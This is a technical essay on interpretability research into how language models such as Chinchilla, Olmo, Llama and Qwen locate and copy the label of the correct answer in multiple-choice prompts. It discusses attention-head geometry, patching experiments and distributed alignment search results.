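Four points span at most three dimensions, and if they don't lie in one plane, they always form a tetrahedron. If the keys encoded only letters, one would expect four clusters, for A, B, C and D. If they encoded only item numbers, one would also expect four clusters, for first, second, third and fourth, so the two plots could look identical.

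The keys of L40 H62 separate the four labels in different directions, so they do not encode the item number as a single quantity. If they did, the clusters would lie along a line.

Even a very regular tetrahedron would be weak evidence about meaning. A tetrahedron is a three-dimensional simplex, the shape formed by points that are all as independent as possible. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which a classification network's categories converge to the corners of a simplex at the final layer, whatever the categories are. Choosing one of four labels is also classification, so it could produce a tetrahedron regardless of what the labels mean.

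A dispute about the geometry of concepts in language models illustrates the same point more clearly. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues represented categories as polytopes (many-cornered shapes, of which simplices are the simplest) and tested this on Gemma and Llama 3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with categories made of random objects, and these also formed simplices. The animal categories still formed simplices when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained.

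That objection only partly applies to the Chinchilla result. It depends on a space with thousands of dimensions and a transformation that pushes vectors towards right angles, and the Chinchilla analysis uses neither. Unlike with random categories, the queries also line up with the matching keys, and the three dimensions are enough to reproduce the head's effect. These are good reasons to think that the head uses the subspace to select a label, but they don't show whether it selects by place or by letter.

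#### What longer lists look like

The limit of three dimensions applies only to lists of four, and results on longer lists in open models suggest that the code for an item's place in a list can be surprisingly compact. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) used prompts with nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box contained a given object, such as the jam. They studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that attend from the final position to the label of the right box.

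Their method starts from a feature that the researcher chooses, such as place in the list. They average the product $q k^\top$ over keys that match the query in this feature, do the same for keys that don't, and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

If the two sets of keys differ only in the chosen feature, everything else cancels in $\Delta C$, and an SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which queries and keys encode that feature. An object's position in the list usually took up only two or three dimensions, and its identity took up nine or ten. These numbers didn't seem to depend on how many objects were in the list.

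Nine centred clusters could span up to eight dimensions, so these heads don't give each position its own direction. If Chinchilla's heads use a similar code, testing them on lists of nine options would be more informative than testing them on lists of four. Finding a three-dimensional subspace with nine options would suggest that the heads encode position, since nine unrelated letters would probably need more dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues didn't run this test, and MMLU has only four options per question.

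The open models also show that one head can use both kinds of information. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues swapped the coordinates of the right box's key with those of a wrong box's key, first in one subspace at a time and then in both. Swapping either the place or the object coordinates moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The object here is the jam, not the letter on its box, so this isn't direct evidence about letter identity. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) also found that a low-dimensional subspace of a model's activations encodes place in a list, and that changing the place there made the model assign a different object to a given box.

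### The evidence against token position

Token position is easier to test because it varies between ordinary prompts. If one question is 30 tokens longer than another, all its labels come 30 tokens later. Lieberum and colleagues give two arguments that this shift doesn't affect the heads.

The patching experiment used two independently sampled prompts, so they generally differed in length and had their labels at different token positions. If the queries and keys relied on token positions, patching should have worked badly at both full and low rank.

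This is probably weaker than it looks, because the procedure takes both the query and the keys from the second prompt. A query for "token 110" would still match the key from token 110 in that prompt, and the patch would then transfer the attention to the corresponding label in the first prompt, wherever that label is. A stricter test would take only the query from the second prompt and keep the first prompt's keys.

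The other argument, based on the clusters, is stronger. The label C appears at many different token positions across the 1,024 prompts, but its keys form one tight cluster. If the keys mainly encoded token position, they would be spread out, and the key at C in a short prompt could resemble the key at A in a long one. The paper concludes only that it can partially rule out token position, which is fair, since the three components leave out some of the variance. Still, token position looks very unlikely to be the main way of finding the right label.

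### What the values encode

The head copies whichever letter it attends to, so the values that supply this letter seem to encode its identity and nothing about whether it is correct. Lieberum and colleagues also traced where the identity information comes from.

With all its attention on label $j$, where the residual stream is $x_j$, head $h$ would add this to the logits:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U\, W_O^h\, W_V^h\, x_j$$

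Here $W_V^h$ is the matrix that turns the stream into a value. The formula is linear for a fixed RMS, so it can be applied to the whole stream at any depth or to the output of a single component. Applying it to the whole stream showed that the letter's identity grew steadily stronger from layer to layer.

An analysis of single components showed that nearly all of the growth comes from MLPs at the label positions, mostly after layer 15. Many MLPs each contribute a small part, while attention heads contribute little, except possibly those in the first layer. The MLPs do the same thing whichever option is correct, as expected from the causal mask.

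The encoding of the token C must already contain the information that it is a C, since nothing later could otherwise recover it. The model probably needs dozens of layers because its MLPs rewrite this information into directions that the correct-letter heads can read. An MLP that helps one correct-letter head can matter much less to another, so the heads don't fully share the subspace from which they read the letter.

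Lieberum and colleagues call these components "symbol binding MLPs", which is slightly misleading. The MLPs can't connect the symbol C with "sunlight", because that word comes later in the prompt. They strengthen the representation of the symbol's identity. The connection with the option text depends on the query, which gets its information from other heads.

Nobody has explained what causes these MLPs to strengthen the letter, or shown whether they also produce the keys. The second question matters for the distinction between place and letter, because if the same MLP outputs feed both the keys and the values, it would be unsurprising for the keys to contain some letter identity as well.

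The three-dimensional approximation of the values is much more limited than that of the queries and keys. It comes from the letters A to D, so there is no reason to expect it to contain a direction for Q or 4. The team therefore kept the full values in its tests with changed labels. It also suggests that the heads may be unable to promote other labels at all, because each head's output is limited to 128 dimensions. That should be enough for 26 capital letters, but a head may still have learned to copy only some of them.

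To extend the tetrahedron example to the values, suppose that attending fully to a label raises its letter by 1 logit relative to the average of the four and lowers each of the others by 1/3 logit. The query that equals $k_C$ then adds 0.93 to C, and the half-length query adds 0.61. The query between B and C adds 0.25 to each of them, so the head carries the model's uncertainty between B and C through to the output.

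### The head as pseudocode

Lieberum and colleagues wrote the whole operation of a correct-letter head as a few lines of pseudocode. In words, it does the following:

1. Get an item number from the residual stream at each position. These are the keys.
2. Get the number of the correct item from the stream at the final position. This is the query.
3. Find the position whose item number has the largest dot product with the correct one.
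4. Get the identity of the token at that position from the values.
5. Increase that token's logit, using the output matrix.

This code is ordinary attention with its parts named. Even if the names are right, it simplifies the head in two ways. Step 3 picks a single label, whereas a real head can divide its attention between B and C. The code also has no separate step for ignoring tokens that aren't labels, a function the team attributes to the average query.

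The names are more doubtful, and the paper calls them correct only to a first approximation. The values support "token identity" well, at least for the letters A to D. "Item number" is a hypothesis that normal prompts can't confirm, because replacing it with "letter" in the first three steps of the code would give the same answer on every prompt with the labels A to D in their usual order.

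## What happens in Chinchilla when the labels change

Changing the labels can separate item number from letter identity. If O, E, B and P replace A, B, C and D in the example, "sunlight" is still the third item, but its letter is now B. A head that matches item numbers should work as before. A head that matches letters would need codes for O, E and P, which are probably rare as option labels. Its code for B would also now belong to the third option instead of the second.

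Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three-dimensional subspace encodes something like "Nth item in a list", and they tested this with five changes to the prompt:

- random capital letters as labels, such as OEBP
- random capital letters in alphabetical order, such as MNOP
- the numbers 1 to 4 as labels
- full stops or semicolons between the options instead of line breaks
- no opening sentence (the usual prompt starts by describing a knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions)

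The last two tests keep each option's position and letter the same, and check whether the subspace depends on how the prompt looks.

### How much of the loss the subspace recovers

For each label change, the team again patched in attention from a second prompt, once using all 128 dimensions of the queries and keys and once using only the three dimensions found on ordinary A-to-D prompts. They then compared the losses on the second prompt's answer.

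Full-rank attention can use any information in the queries and keys, including a code for the letter O, while the three-dimensional version can use only the directions that distinguish A, B, C and D. If the three-dimensional version does much worse on relabelled prompts, some of the information the heads use there lies outside those directions.

Changing the separators or removing the opening sentence made no significant difference. With random letters as labels, the three-dimensional attention did significantly worse, but it still achieved between a third and a half of the loss reduction from full-rank attention. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly even without any patch, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute.

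The partial recovery with random letters doesn't prove that the subspace encodes place. The query and the keys come from the same relabelled prompt, so they only have to match each other, and they could do so with a pure letter code if the code for O overlapped with the subspace. By chance, this overlap should be small, because a random direction in 128 dimensions keeps on average 3/128 of its squared length, about 2%, in a three-dimensional subspace. In the tetrahedron example, the dot product of 3 would shrink to 0.07, and attention to the right label would drop from 95% to 27%, barely above an even split. But the codes for different letters may well share directions, so it is also necessary to check where the new keys point.

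### Same direction, smaller size

Lieberum and colleagues compared each query and key from the changed prompts with the original key cluster for the same place in the list. For OEBP, they compared the key at O with the A cluster and the key at B with the C cluster. This is a stricter test than the patch, because a key that encoded "the letter B" would point towards the B cluster instead of the C cluster.

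The new keys usually pointed in almost the same direction as the old ones. The queries were less consistent, but their cosine similarity with the matching cluster was mostly above 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The main difference was that projections onto the original clusters were smaller for random letters than for ordinary prompts, and smaller still for numbers. The new keys therefore lay closer to the average key.

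This is the best evidence in the paper for an item-number feature, since a pure letter code gives no obvious reason for O to resemble A when O comes first. The cosine of 0.6 for the queries is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because a query can be that close to one label and almost as close to another. In a regular tetrahedron, a query halfway between two labels has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each.

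Shrinking alone can do a lot of damage. In the tetrahedron example, the query has a dot product of 3 with the right key and −1 with each of the others. If the deviations of the query and the keys all shrink by a factor $s$, these dot products shrink by $s^2$, and the attention to the right label is

$$a = \frac{e^{3s^2}}{e^{3s^2} + 3e^{-s^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-4s^2}}$$

The last column below again assumes that full attention to a label raises its letter by 1 logit relative to the average of the four, and that the head can raise the new letters as well as the old ones.

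| Size of query and keys | Attention to the right label | Net effect on its letter |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% | 0.93 |
| Three quarters | 76% | 0.68 |
| Half | 48% | 0.30 |
| One quarter | 30% | 0.07 |

Halving the vectors removes about two thirds of the head's effect, even though they still point in the right direction. A head could therefore lose much of its usefulness on random letters without ranking a wrong label above the correct one.

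### A mixed code or a weak item number

Lieberum and colleagues give two possible explanations for the weaker performance with random letters. The heads may encode a mix of the answer's position and its letter. Or they may use a general item-number feature that works less well for lists labelled XPBG, for example, because the model has seen far fewer of these than lists labelled ABCD.

Suppose that $P_n$ is the direction for place $n$ and $L_m$ the direction for letter $m$. A mixed code would give the label at place $n$ with letter $m$ a key like

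$$k = \alpha P_n + \beta L_m$$

With A to D in their usual order, each position always has the same letter, so the position and letter parts look like one longer vector. When O replaces A, the letter part mostly drops out of the subspace, leaving $\alpha P_1$. A weak item-number feature would instead give $\gamma P_1$, with a smaller $\gamma$ for unfamiliar lists. If $\alpha = \gamma = 0.5$, the two explanations give the same vector. Both predict the observed unchanged direction and smaller size, so neither the recovered loss nor the projections can distinguish them.

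A better test would shuffle the familiar letters, so that the options are labeled C, A, D, B. Shuffling makes the letter signal point to a different option, while using new letters can only remove the signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note a similar limitation of their direct pointers, which fail when the token they refer to is missing from the new prompt.

One could then take the query from an ordinary prompt where the third option, C, is right, and match it with the keys of the shuffled prompt. A query for "third item" should find the label D. A query for "the letter C" should find the first label. With the tetrahedron's numbers, the predictions are:

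| What the head encodes | Attention to the first label (C) | Attention to the third label (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 95% | 2% |
| Equal mix of place and letter | 44% | 44% |
| Item number, with keys at half size | 10% | 71% |

The exact percentages depend on the invented geometry, but a weak item number alone would not easily explain a pull towards the first label. In their informal summary, Lieberum and colleagues mention shuffling ABCD as a way to track the feature "line labelled B", but the paper's list of changes doesn't include it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later used prompts in which place and letter predict different answers, though only in open models.

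The letters MNOP are unusual as labels but their order is familiar, so a clearly better result with them than with OEBP would suggest that familiarity with the sequence matters. The paper doesn't discuss the two conditions separately.

Some evidence from newer models suggests that familiarity can't be the whole explanation. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images. In Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, the names of Greek letters worked about as well as ordinary letters and better than numbers or Roman numerals, although Greek letter names probably weren't common option labels in training.

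The attention of label-copying heads followed a similar order. The gap between the most attended label and the runner-up averaged 0.65 for capitals, 0.62 for Greek letters and 0.54 for numbers. But Greek letters also have a well-known sequence, so the models may have learned them as a list even if they rarely encountered them in exams. The study didn't include random capitals, which would be a closer comparison with Chinchilla.

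Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use both general features, such as place in a list, and specific ones, such as token identity. That seems a reasonable guess, because little in training would make the model separate the two. Lieberum later suggested that a cleaner feature would probably require randomising the labels during training. The experiments support the claim about general features better than the claim about specific ones, because a weak item-number feature would explain the same results. Wong and colleagues say the Chinchilla work suggests that the heads may encode a letter's place in the list, which is a fair summary as long as it stays tentative. Item number alone doesn't fully account for these heads, because it doesn't explain why the same place produces a weaker signal under different labels.

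### Why the result for numbers is weak evidence

The number condition changed much more than the labels, so the failure on numbers is not strong evidence against the idea that the heads use item number. If only the labels had changed, the failure would count heavily, because 1 to 4 is about the most familiar list there is, and heads that simply looked for the third item should have no trouble finding a 3.

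Chinchilla's tokenizer would have turned a number and its brackets into a single token, so Lieberum and colleagues wrote the labels as "1:" instead of "(1)". They also replaced the last line, "Answer: (", with "The correct number is number", so the query came from a word instead of an open bracket. The model spread its probability over several ways of writing the answer, so the score had to combine five of them, such as "1", "1." and "one".

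Avoiding the merged token was sensible, because Rosenthal and colleagues found that formats without a separate label token lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 by 43% on average, although Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL still performed well. But a fair comparison would also need letters in the new format, with labels like "A:" and a matching last line. Without this control, we can't tell whether the numbers or the new format caused the failure.

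Chinchilla's poor performance is another problem. If the model doesn't identify the right option in the second prompt, its query has no correct item number to carry over, so even a perfect item-number head would look useless.

The attention pattern also suggests that the heads fail differently with numbers than with random letters. In an informal check, the team found that the values at the number labels seemed intact, but the heads gave those labels almost no attention. Shrinking the deviations can't produce this by itself, since it only makes the attention more even among the four labels. In the earlier example, there are 100 other tokens, each with a score of 0, and the shared terms add 5 to every label's score. If the deviations shrink to zero, the labels together still get 86% of the attention. If the shared terms are removed as well, the labels get only 4%.

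The heads probably don't recognise the numbers as labels at all. This would fit the team's guess that the average query encodes "is this any label?", if that feature responds specifically to capital letters in brackets. The failure would then be little evidence about whether the rest of the query encodes a label's position or its letter. In the image-question models, the same label-copying heads still attended to numbers, though somewhat less decisively than to letters, so Chinchilla's near-total failure isn't typical of numbered labels.

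### New letters in the values, and mixed labels

The three-dimensional values performed badly on relabelled prompts, so all these tests used the full values. Reducing the value at O to the dimensions found for A to D would leave a blend of those four letters, and the head would then promote letters that may not be in the prompt. The queries and keys could still encode item number, because a key for "first item" can stay the same whether the label is A or O, while the value has to produce a different letter.

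Even with the full values, the measurements don't predict what happens with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, Lieberum and colleagues' example of an unusual, possibly adversarial input. They measured how each key compares with its original cluster, but attention depends on how the four keys in a prompt compare with each other. C and D are still in their usual places in this list, so the difficulty comes from mixing keys of different sizes.

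Suppose the number keys shrink to a quarter of their size while the keys for C and D stay the same. With a full-size query, the head gives C 91% of its attention among the labels when C is right, but gives the label 1 58% when 1 is right. Suppose the number labels also lose the shared terms, worth 5 points in the example. When 1 is right, the label 1 then gets 2% of the attention, while C and D get 49% each. The head would then promote two wrong answers, even though its query correctly encodes "first item".

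## Position and letter as separate variables in open models

With open models, anyone can patch any layer and choose prompts in which the item number and the letter lead to different answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, and on the Colors copying task. They put the right answer in each of the four positions under three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). A model that favours one letter or position can't do well on all 12 versions.

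### One head in layer 24 of Olmo

The basic patching experiment uses two versions of a question, both with the labels A to D but with the right answer in different places. Olmo must answer both correctly. The experiment replaces the residual stream at the final position after one layer with the stream from the other version, and repeats this for each layer. From layer 24 of 32 onwards, the output decisively follows the inserted stream.

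The stream after layer 24 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result alone doesn't show which component matters. Patching the attention output and the MLP output of each layer separately pointed to attention in layer 24. Patching individual heads on some of the HellaSwag questions then pointed to a single head in that layer.

Later layers turn the choice into a specific letter. According to vocabulary projection, the attention outputs of layers 26, 27 and 29 widen the gap between the chosen letter's score and those of the other three. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably raise any letter's score, and some of these heads favour particular letters, much like the single-letter heads in Chinchilla. Olmo's MLPs raise all four scores by about the same amount, unlike the letter-specific MLPs in Chinchilla.

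One head seems to bring the choice to the final position, and a few later heads seem to convert it into a letter. This resembles the relation between L24 H18 and the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla (both heads are in layer 24, but this is a coincidence, since Chinchilla has 80 layers). But the evidence for Olmo's head is its effect under patching, which doesn't show where it attends, so it could read the chosen option's text, its label, or something else.

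The key layers in Olmo were the same on Colors, MMLU and HellaSwag, although the model does much better on some of these than on others. In an older Olmo model, examined in an earlier version of the study, how the letters' probabilities changed across layers depended on which letter the model was about to give, and hardly on whether that letter was right. Both results suggest that these layers handle the format of the answer, regardless of whether it is correct.

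### Letters that aren't in the prompt

When the labels are Q/Z/R/X, the middle layers of Olmo and Qwen give noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though these letters aren't among the options. Olmo then switches abruptly to the printed labels at layer 29, and Qwen does so at layer 23. The same happens with O/E/B/P. The patching results are consistent with the projection. When the inserted stream comes from a prompt with unusual letters, Olmo's output decisively favours the new letter only from layer 29.

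Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this detour for Olmo and Qwen but not for Llama 3.1 8B. In the earlier version of their study, which used two options per question, Llama 2 13B Chat promoted C and D straight away when those were the labels, while the older Olmo model promoted A and B first and switched to C and D at layer 30. In patching experiments, the choice entered Llama's residual stream gradually over about six layers, but in Olmo it depended on a single layer. The detour is therefore not a general feature of how models answer multiple-choice questions.

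The most informative result came from using 1/2/3/4 as labels. The scores for A to D then stay negligible, so the model does not favor those letters before switching to the numbers. Yet when Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between an A/B/C/D prompt and a 1/2/3/4 prompt with the right answer in the same position, the key layer was again 29, not 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 encodes the token at that position.

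The suggestion depends on comparing two experiments. The first patches between two A-to-D prompts, which changes both the place and the letter of the right answer, so layer 24 could contain information about either. The second patches between letters and numbers, which changes only the symbol. If the residual stream after layer 24 already determined the printed symbol, the second patch should have changed the answer there, but it didn't. The information that arrives in layer 24 therefore appears to specify the place but not the symbol.

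A correct-letter head would produce this pattern. Suppose the stream after layer 24 contains "third item", and a head in a later layer uses it to look up a label. Inserting "third item" from a lettered prompt into a numbered one changes nothing if the third item was already right, because the head still looks at the numbered prompt and finds a 3. Only a patch after the lookup can insert a C. (This is an interpretation of the patching results. The study presents its own version in a footnote, as one possible explanation.)

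The detour is harder to interpret. Perhaps the model represents "fourth item" partly as "D" and translates it into the printed label later, which would be close to the mixed code that Lieberum and colleagues proposed for Chinchilla. Alternatively, the middle layers may favour common answer letters whenever the prompt looks like an exam question. Even with ordinary labels, Qwen has a fairly strong early preference for A at layer 20, which may just reflect how common the token is. The numbered prompts are some evidence against the first explanation being complete, because the model finds the right position in them without any visible sign of the letters A to D.

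A late switch might also make a model more fragile, since it leaves few layers in which to correct a mistake. The accuracy figures in *MIB* loosely fit this idea. On its version of the colour task, Llama 3.1 8B drops only from 92% to 90% with random letters, while Gemma 2 2B drops from 100% to 70% and Qwen 2.5 0.5B from 100% to 52%. With numbers, all three stay at 94% or above. But the models differ in size, which could explain the pattern just as well.

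### A causal model with two steps

*MIB* tests the idea of separate position and letter variables directly. It starts from a causal model, which here means a small explicit algorithm that one can compare with the network. The algorithm has two steps:

1. Find the item number of the right answer.
2. Look up the label at that place in the list. This gives the answer token.

This is nearly the same as the pseudocode for Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. The first step maps each prompt to a number from 1 to 4 without specifying how the network computes that number.

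Swapping one variable between prompts can distinguish position from letter. For example, a base prompt might have the labels A/B/C/D and the second option correct, so the model answers B. A second prompt might have the labels Q/Z/R/X and the fourth option correct, so the model answers X.

The model normally answers B to the base prompt. Replacing the item number in the base run with its value from the second prompt makes the algorithm look up the fourth label of the base prompt and return D. Replacing the answer token with its value from the second prompt instead makes the algorithm return X, even though X isn't an option in the base prompt.

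*MIB* also uses second prompts that change only the place or only the letters. For the same base prompt, the predictions are:

| Second prompt | After swapping the item number | After swapping the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D, fourth option correct | D | D |
| Q/Z/R/X, second option correct | B | Z |
| Q/Z/R/X, fourth option correct | D | X |

The score, usually called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of prompt pairs on which the network's answer after the corresponding swap in its activations matches the one the algorithm predicts.

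If the three kinds of pair in the table count equally, the floor for the item number is about 33%, because a bad method can score that much. A swap with no effect leaves the answer at B, which is right for the item number in one row out of three. A swap that carries over everything gives D, Z and X, which also matches the item number in one row out of three. For the answer token, a swap with no effect scores 0% and a swap of everything scores 100%.

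### How distributed alignment search works

The remaining problem is to find the part of the network that corresponds to "item number". It need not be a single neuron, or even a set of neurons, because the information may lie along directions that combine many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such directions by gradient descent. For the item number it works like this:

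1. Choose a layer and a token, for example the final position after layer 15.
2. Start with a few random directions at right angles to each other.
3. Run the second prompt and save its vector at that place.
4. Run the base prompt, but replace its vector's coordinates along the chosen directions with the saved ones. Leave the rest of the vector alone.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is D in the example.
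6. Rotate the directions slightly so that D becomes more likely, and repeat with other pairs. The weights of the language model stay fixed throughout.
7. Measure the score on questions that weren't part of the training.

With the learned directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, step 4 changes the base vector $h_b$ to

$$h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ is the saved vector from the second prompt.

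*MIB* fixes the number of directions in advance, at 16 for the item number and half of the residual stream's dimensions for the answer token. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how compactly a model stores the item number. Four positions need at most three dimensions, so 16 is more than enough.

For comparison, *MIB* includes four other methods. The simplest swaps the full vector without any training. Masking learns which of the vector's ordinary coordinates to swap. The other two also learn a mask, one over principal components and the other over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a vector with a small number of active features.

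### The scores

*MIB* tests two tokens at every layer, the final one and the label of the right option. It uses whichever token scores better at each layer and reports the mean over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Colours" is *MIB*'s extended version of the copying task, and "ARC" is ARC-Easy.

Scores for the item number, in per cent:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, colours | Llama 3.1 8B, colours | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | Gemma 2 2B, ARC | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC |
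|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Masking | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

Scores for the answer token, in per cent:

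| Method | Gemma 2 2B, colours | Llama 3.1 8B, colours | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | Gemma 2 2B, ARC | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) | 88 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Masking | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) | 82 (99) | 85 (100) |
| Principal components | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) | 78 (98) | 84 (100) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | – | 70 (89) | 74 (94) |
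| Full vector | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) | 63 (100) | 68 (100) |

The best-layer scores for the answer token aren't very informative. The full vector at the final position after the last layer determines the output, so swapping it must reproduce the second prompt's answer. The high means for DAS are more interesting, but they aren't very surprising. One of the two tested tokens is the label itself, and its vector has to contain the letter, so swapping the letter's identity there should make a copying head output the new letter.

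The item number is the real test. The full vector's means are poor, at 43 to 49% against a floor of about 33%, which makes sense if most layers contain neither variable in pure form. Its best layers reach 68 to 77% in Gemma and Llama and 99% in Qwen. In that Qwen layer, swapping the full vector nearly always changes the item number without changing the letter. This is the strongest single result for a separate item-number variable, because it doesn't depend on a learned subspace.

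In the best layer, DAS outperforms the full vector by 12 to 23 points in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, DAS isolates the item number first at the label of the correct option in the middle layers, and later at the final position. *MIB* takes this as support for the two-step algorithm.

The first location looks strange because of the causal mask, but the label can contain its own item number. If tokens of the option text copy this number from the label, and another head then copies it to the final position, changing "second" to "fourth" at the label would make the model look up D. The experiment doesn't trace this route, so this explanation is a guess.

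All these scores exclude prompts that the model answers wrongly. This matters most for Qwen, which fails on about half of the colour questions with random letters. Its 99% score applies only when symbol binding succeeds. When it fails, the item number could be missing, or it could be present but the lookup goes wrong.

### What a learned subspace can prove

A high DAS score is better evidence than a probe's success at reading the item number from the activations, because it means that changing the activations changes the answer as predicted on new questions. DAS can also fail. When *MIB* used it to look for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, the best layer reached only 35% in Gemma and 65% in Llama.

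The addition task also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama when the pairs were designed so that the carry always changed, but it failed completely on randomly chosen pairs. The subspace had probably captured the tens digit of the answer, which always changed along with the carry in the designed pairs. The multiple-choice pairs with both a new position and new letters are meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

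#### Directions that only matter under a swap

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler problem, in which a learned direction has an effect that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. A made-up case shows how. Suppose a vector has two directions at right angles, $u$ and $v$:

- The coordinate along $u$ differs by 4 between prompts with the second and the fourth option correct, but no later component reads it.
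- Later components do read $v$, and a higher value makes D more likely. On ordinary prompts, though, this coordinate is always 0.

Swapping the full vector changes only the coordinate along $u$, so the answer stays the same. Now suppose DAS learns the direction halfway between them, $d = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. The swap then adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\, d = 2u + 2v$$

and the coordinate along $v$ jumps to 2. D becomes more likely, although neither direction does this in the normal model. Such directions are likely to exist in large activation spaces, and the same thing can happen with subspaces of many dimensions.

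In the example, the remaining direction, $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, would add $2u - 2v$ and cancel the effect exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whose Effect Is It?*. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that this is common and largely due to the training objective. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a single learned direction in the last state before the output moved the model's judgement of a film review about three times as far as replacing the entire review did. That direction came from DAS with a cross-entropy objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger effect. When they changed only the objective, to match the size of effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

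*MIB* also trains DAS with cross-entropy, so the worry applies. But DAS beating the full vector is not enough to show that the item-number result is an artefact. When both the place and the letters change, the full vector should do worse because it brings the letter X along with "fourth item". The fair comparison uses pairs in which only the place changes, where swapping either the item number or the full vector should turn B into D. If the learned subspace raised D much more than the full vector did, part of its effect would be suspect. The published scores are not enough to check this, because they only record the top-ranked token.

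This objection doesn't affect Qwen's result, because the full vector alone gets 99%. For Llama and Gemma, the full vector also scores well above the floor at its best layers, so the item number is probably real there too. The additional 12 to 23 points from DAS could come from a cleaner separation of place and letter or from directions like $d$.

#### Place, or the usual letter for that place

A subspace can also behave like one variable but be made up of others. In the original DAS study, a subspace perfectly matched a relation between word meanings, but it could be decomposed into representations of the individual words.

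Something similar could apply to the item number. The base prompts in *MIB* have the labels A to D in their usual order, so the fourth item is always D. If a model represents "fourth item" internally as "the option that would normally be D", swapping this code also gives D. The test rules out a code for the printed letter, which would give X, but not a code for the usual letter, which the detour through A to D in Olmo and Qwen might reflect. Base prompts with the labels in the order C, A, D, B would help, as they would for Chinchilla.

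DAS tests only the algorithm it is given. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) groups it with methods that first hypothesise an algorithm and then search the network for a match. As *MIB* acknowledges, a good match for one variable doesn't show that the rest of the algorithm is right. It also doesn't rule out other algorithms that would match equally well.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a competition based on the benchmark improved the scores for causal variables with low-dimensional, non-linear projections. A non-linear projection may find a variable that a linear method misses. But the more a projection can learn, the more of the task it might solve by itself, so a higher score isn't necessarily better evidence about the model.

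### Attention margins in Qwen2.5-VL

A model that has the item number still has to find the label, and it seems to do this better for some labels than for others. Rosenthal and colleagues measured how well Qwen2.5-VL does this by each head's margin, the gap in attention between the top two labels.

They then listed the ten heads with the largest average margins for capitals, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals. Four heads appeared on all four lists, in layers 14, 17, 20 and 24. The results for these four on V*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution images, were:

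| Labels | Attention margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Capital letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

Accuracy falls in the same order as the margin, and the two have a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was also 0.93 for the same heads on A-OKVQA, another set of image questions, although Rosenthal and colleagues had chosen the heads using V*Bench.

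This is to be expected if the heads copy what they attend to. In the tetrahedron example, if the leftover attention is split evenly among the wrong labels, the head's net effect on the right letter equals its margin. If the keys shrink under unfamiliar labels, as they did in Chinchilla, the net effect and the margin would fall together.

The same four heads are among the most decisive for four different sets of labels, which also fits a shared item-number code. Heads that matched particular letters would have no obvious reason to work for Roman numerals.

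Still, the correlations are weaker evidence than a value of 0.93 would usually be. The A-OKVQA correlation comes from four label sets, and a correlation that strong among four independent points has a p-value of about 0.07. The margin also ignores whether the head attends to the right label, so a head that strongly favors a wrong label scores just as well. Nobody changed the attention to test whether accuracy would change too. Unusual labels might instead disturb an earlier step and leave the model less sure which option is right, which would lower both the margin and the accuracy.

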